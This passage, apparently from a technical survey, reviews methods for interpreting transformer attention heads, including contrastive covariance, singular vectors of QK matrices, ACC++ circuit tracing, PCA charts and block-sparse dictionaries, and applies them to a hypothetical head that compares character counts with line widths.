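A singular value decomposition then writes $\Delta C$ as a sum of terms, each with a query direction, a key direction and a singular value that gives its size. The rank is the number of terms needed to reach 99% of the sum of the squared singular values, and it estimates how many dimensions the head uses to match colours. The directions in those terms span the query and key subspaces.

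Lee and colleagues first tested the method on single heads that they had trained to find one of 16 items by two hidden variables. The method recovered the correct rank of both variables as long as the head had more dimensions than the two variables needed in total. One variable consisted of three random signs, so its values formed the corners of a cube. The keys and queries in the recovered subspace formed the same cube, and matching keys and queries shared a corner. When the researchers swapped the coordinates of two keys in both subspaces, all the attention moved from the correct item to the other item. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had much less effect. When a head had too few dimensions, it packed both variables into overlapping directions, and the estimated ranks were wrong.

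The researchers then studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and repeated the interventions in Qwen3-4B. Some heads attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category, such as fruits. In Llama, each of five categories had a rank of 1. Other heads help answer questions such as which of nine boxes contains the jam. They can find the box by the word "jam" or by the jam's position in the list. The word took up nine or ten dimensions and the position two or three. Swapping either part of the keys moved some of the attention to another box, and swapping both moved most of it.

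List position is the most similar of these variables to a character count because it is ordered. But the method counted pairs as matching only when their positions were equal, so it treated a difference of one place the same as a difference of six. One version of the toy task used continuous variables, and the head again had to find equal values. The paper shows that heads can match an ordered variable in a small subspace, but it doesn't test a comparison at an offset.

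We can work out what the method would find in the idealised head with three equally weighted frequencies and an offset of seven. The researcher has to choose a difference $m$ between width and count that counts as a match. If the counts are spread evenly around the whole circle and the mismatched widths are random, $\Delta C$ has one block for each frequency, and each block is proportional to the rotation $R_{7-m}$. A rotation doesn't change singular values, so every choice of $m$ gives the same rank and the same subspaces. The trace, which is the sum of the diagonal entries, does change, because it equals the average score of the matched pairs minus that of the mismatched ones:

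| Difference treated as a match | Rank | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 17 | 6 | 0.78 |
| 27 | 6 | 0.27 |
| 47 | 6 | −0.44 |

A researcher who guessed the wrong offset would thus still find the right subspaces, and could then find the offset by looking for the difference with the highest trace. The trace is also useful because it stays the same under the changes of coordinates inside a head that alter cosines and singular values. The published method stops at the rank and the subspaces, so the scan over differences would be an extra step.

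The 99% rule could also cut off part of a curve. If the three waves had weights in the ratio 1 to 1/4 to 1/9, the rule would count five dimensions instead of six and lose half of the fastest wave, which helps sharpen the peak.

As Lee and colleagues acknowledge, the method's main limitation is that someone has to define a match first. They see unsupervised decomposition as the natural next step but expect it to be difficult, because features differ in rank and several components may make a head attend to the same token.

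### Singular vectors of the QK matrix

Applied to a head's weights instead of its activations, the same decomposition needs no labels. It gives pairs of directions, $\alpha_n$ for the current token and $\beta_n$ for the earlier one, with singular values $\sigma_n$. The attention score becomes

$$x^{\top} W_{QK}\, y = \sum_n \sigma_n\,(x\cdot\alpha_n)(\beta_n\cdot y)$$

Franco and Crovella (2024) used this formula on GPT-2 small in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*. Their test sentences resembled "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Each head has up to 64 terms. They treated the largest set of terms whose sum was zero or less as noise. This usually left 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three.

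To find out why so few terms matter, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella trained a toy model that learned its features and a head's weights together (*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, 2026). They required the head to respond to 20 particular pairs of features, and after training, each of these features lined up with a singular vector. The features had also become nearly perpendicular to one another, which this alignment requires because singular vectors are perpendicular.

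In Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough to account for the attention of the heads the researchers examined, and the number fell during training. When they rotated the singular vectors at random, a few terms were no longer enough, so the effect doesn't come just from a few large singular values. Some of the largest contributions came from terms with the smallest singular values. Simplifying a head by keeping only its largest singular values could therefore delete the terms that matter.

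Character counts don't fit the toy model well, because neighbouring counts have similar vectors, which cannot be perpendicular. However, the paper allows a feature to occupy a subspace spanned by several singular vectors. In the idealised boundary head, all six non-zero singular values are equal. Any set of perpendicular axes then describes the count's subspace equally well, as long as the width's axes rotate with them, so a single singular vector has no fixed meaning.

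The pairing of the axes is still informative. Each direction for the count is paired with the direction for a width seven characters greater, so the decomposition contains the offset. But a researcher has to know which lengths the directions represent to see the offset, and can't determine this from the weights alone.

ACC++, a method for tracing circuits, uses singular vectors to explain attention on individual prompts. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, describe four steps:

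1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens between which it attends.
2. Split the residual stream at one of the tokens into the outputs of earlier components.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's singular vectors. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal.
4. Rank the signals by their effect on the attention weight, and remove them from the top until that weight falls below a threshold.

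The ranking uses attention after the softmax, so it accounts for competing tokens. The resulting circuits are two to ten times smaller than those of an earlier version, and most signals use just one singular direction.

The researchers also had a language model write a short description of each signal on the Mary-and-John task. For 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the description fitted the signal's strongest examples significantly better than it fitted random text. This test sets a low bar because the researchers intended it only to separate signals from noise.

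For a boundary head, ACC++ could show which earlier components supply the count and along which of the head's singular directions. But it would give a separate list for every prompt. As the count rises, the activation turns within the subspace and its contribution shifts from one singular direction to another, so no single list would show the order of the counts or the offset. Lists of feature pairs have the same weakness, though the ACC++ lists would be shorter. ACC++ has been tested on tasks including greater-than in GPT-2, where the heads mostly copy a number and MLPs do the comparing, but not yet on a comparison at an offset.

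### PCA of a head's queries and keys

HeadVis, Luger and colleagues' tool for exploring attention heads, applies principal component analysis (PCA) separately to each head's queries, keys and outputs. The resulting charts separate the three behaviours of the line-width head. For the head that selects answers to multiple-choice questions, they show one continuous cloud of points, so they don't reveal whether the head has one behaviour or several.

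Luger and colleagues call PCA "a hypothesis-generation tool rather than a test", because high variance doesn't imply an effect on attention. Suppose the queries range from −10 to 10 along one axis, and every key has the value 1 there. This axis could dominate the chart of the queries, but for any given query it adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax's output. A behaviour may also be visible only in dimensions that the chart leaves out.

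Separate charts also lose the angle between the two quantities' curves, which matters for comparisons at an offset. One chart might show the counts along a curve and another the widths, but each has its own axes. Plotting queries and keys together preserves the angle. Lee and colleagues did this for list positions. The first component separated queries from keys, and the next two showed that matching positions lined up.

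They also tried PCA without first restricting the activations to the subspaces from contrastive covariance. List position still appeared in the first few components, but the charts didn't show its rank and couldn't show where the head kept information about the word.

Even in a good joint chart, we can't read the offset until the points are labeled with their counts and widths. With those labels, we can average the queries for each count and the keys for each width, as Dunefsky and colleagues did for string lengths in Llama. We can see the order and the offset in these averages without using probe weights. Contrastive covariance could first narrow the head's space to the dimensions that carry the comparison, and the averages within those dimensions would meet all three requirements. We can take either step only if we already suspect that the head compares a count with a width.

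### Finding curves without labels

Gurnee and colleagues found the curve through Haiku's count features, but they had to group the features by hand. They hope for methods that find such geometric structures automatically. Several methods have appeared since, starting from either an existing dictionary or a new kind of dictionary.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* groups the features of an existing dictionary by whether they are active together. For each token, it records every feature as active ($s_m = 1$) or inactive ($s_m = -1$), and fits an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe interacting magnets:

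$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{m<n} J_{mn}\,s_m s_n + \sum_m h_m s_m\Big)$$

The terms $h_m$ account for how common each feature is. The coupling $J_{mn}$ measures how much two features depend on each other once the model has accounted for the others. It is positive if they tend to be active together and negative if one tends to exclude the other. Either sign can indicate a shared curve, because features that jointly span the curve's subspace are active together, while features that cover separate stretches of the curve exclude each other.

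In a dictionary trained on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, groups of strongly coupled features recovered the curves for temperature and colour, and another for political bias. They also revealed a structure nobody had been looking for, which represents the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Grouping features by the similarity of their directions worked less well, because features on distant parts of a curve may not point in similar directions.

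The paper calls this kind of grouping a workaround, because features that respond to several things blur the couplings. Haiku's count features should suit the method, since their ranges overlap and no more than two are active for most counts. But the couplings only describe features on the same token, and the count and the earlier line width are on different tokens, so the method could find both curves without showing that a head compares them.

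*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) finds groups from the weights of a different kind of autoencoder, without using statistics on which features occur together. Most of the concepts it examined were linear, but some were curved.

Another approach builds the groups into the dictionary. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines dictionaries whose basic unit is a block of several directions instead of a single direction. Training limits the number of active blocks but not the coordinates within them. One block can therefore represent a whole circle of colours, and its coordinates give the position on the circle.

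The blocks in such a dictionary may all be the same size, although curves differ in how many dimensions they need. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a penalty that lets each block shrink to the dimension of its feature, and proves that, under its assumptions, training to the optimum recovers the right subspace. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses images to test whether each group consistently responds to one kind of object, such as baseball gloves.

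These dictionaries would make the search for heads that compare quantities much smaller. A dictionary of 100,000 blocks has 10¹⁰ ordered pairs for each head, compared with 10¹⁴ for the ten million single features in Haiku's dictionary. If a count block and a width block each had six dimensions, their interaction would be one 6 × 6 matrix instead of a scattered set of feature pairs.

However, an unlabelled curve has no units. Following the curve would give us the order of its points, but not whether they run from small to large or large to small. We could use a head's weights to find which point on one curve matches which point on another, but we would still have to measure the lengths those points represent before we could call the match an offset of seven characters. We would then need labels to interpret a candidate head, but no longer to find it.

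No published study appears to have recovered a comparing head in this way. Research on curves has concentrated on activations, and researchers who search for heads without labels have looked for other signs. Xu's *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) ranks heads by the effective number of dimensions in their outputs during training, screens them for known attention patterns, and then deletes the candidates to check that they matter. In every model tested, this method identified a group of three to six induction heads that the model needed.

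The ranking might overlook boundary heads, whose average outputs lie close to a straight line as the number of characters remaining changes. The screen would also need a pattern for attention to a newline near the end of a line, so we would still need to know the behaviour in advance.

### Attention scores of high rank

A method could isolate the right part of a head and still produce something that nobody knows how to interpret. Luger and colleagues contrast heads with MLPs, which researchers can approximate with many simple features that each read one direction and write another. The rank of a head's QK matrix can be as high as the head's dimension, and Luger and colleagues suspect that sums of rank-1 heads can't approximate every real head well.

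A rank-1 score is one number from the current token multiplied by one number from the earlier token. The simplest comparison on a circle already requires two such products:

$$\cos\omega(i+d)\cos\omega k + \sin\omega(i+d)\sin\omega k$$

For an exact match on a circle of 200 characters, the first product is 1 at a width of 100 and 0 at a width of 50, and the second product is the reverse. Someone who studied only one of the products would conclude that the head responds to certain lengths. Only the sum shows that it responds to a difference between lengths.

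Luger and colleagues think most head behaviours may fit within ranks of two to six, a range in which researchers have already interpreted features, but some may need nearly the full rank. Six dimensions contain most of Haiku's count curve, so the boundary head is probably near the top of that range. It is unusually easy to interpret for its rank because the lengths are ordered, so we can replace a 6 × 6 matrix with little more than an offset. We can't do the same for a ten-dimensional match between words, like the one in Llama.

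The rank of the weights is only an upper limit on how many SVD terms a head uses, and *SVD-Attention* (2026) examines whether real inputs need all of them. The sparse results in GPT-2 and Pythia suggest that a single pair of tokens usually needs only a few. But Franco and Crovella found that the relevant singular vectors depend on the input, so a head that uses three terms on each prompt may still need dozens across all text.

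Existing methods for decomposing attention layers have the same problem. Some, such as Low-Rank Sparse Attention, split a head's output into single directions, but Luger and colleagues note that the QK side remains high-rank.

The researchers would like to see one high-rank behaviour explained in full, and suggest the head that selects answers as a candidate. This head may do a single job that can't be divided into simpler parts. But they don't yet have a description precise enough to test against every example, and they don't know whether other heads share the job.
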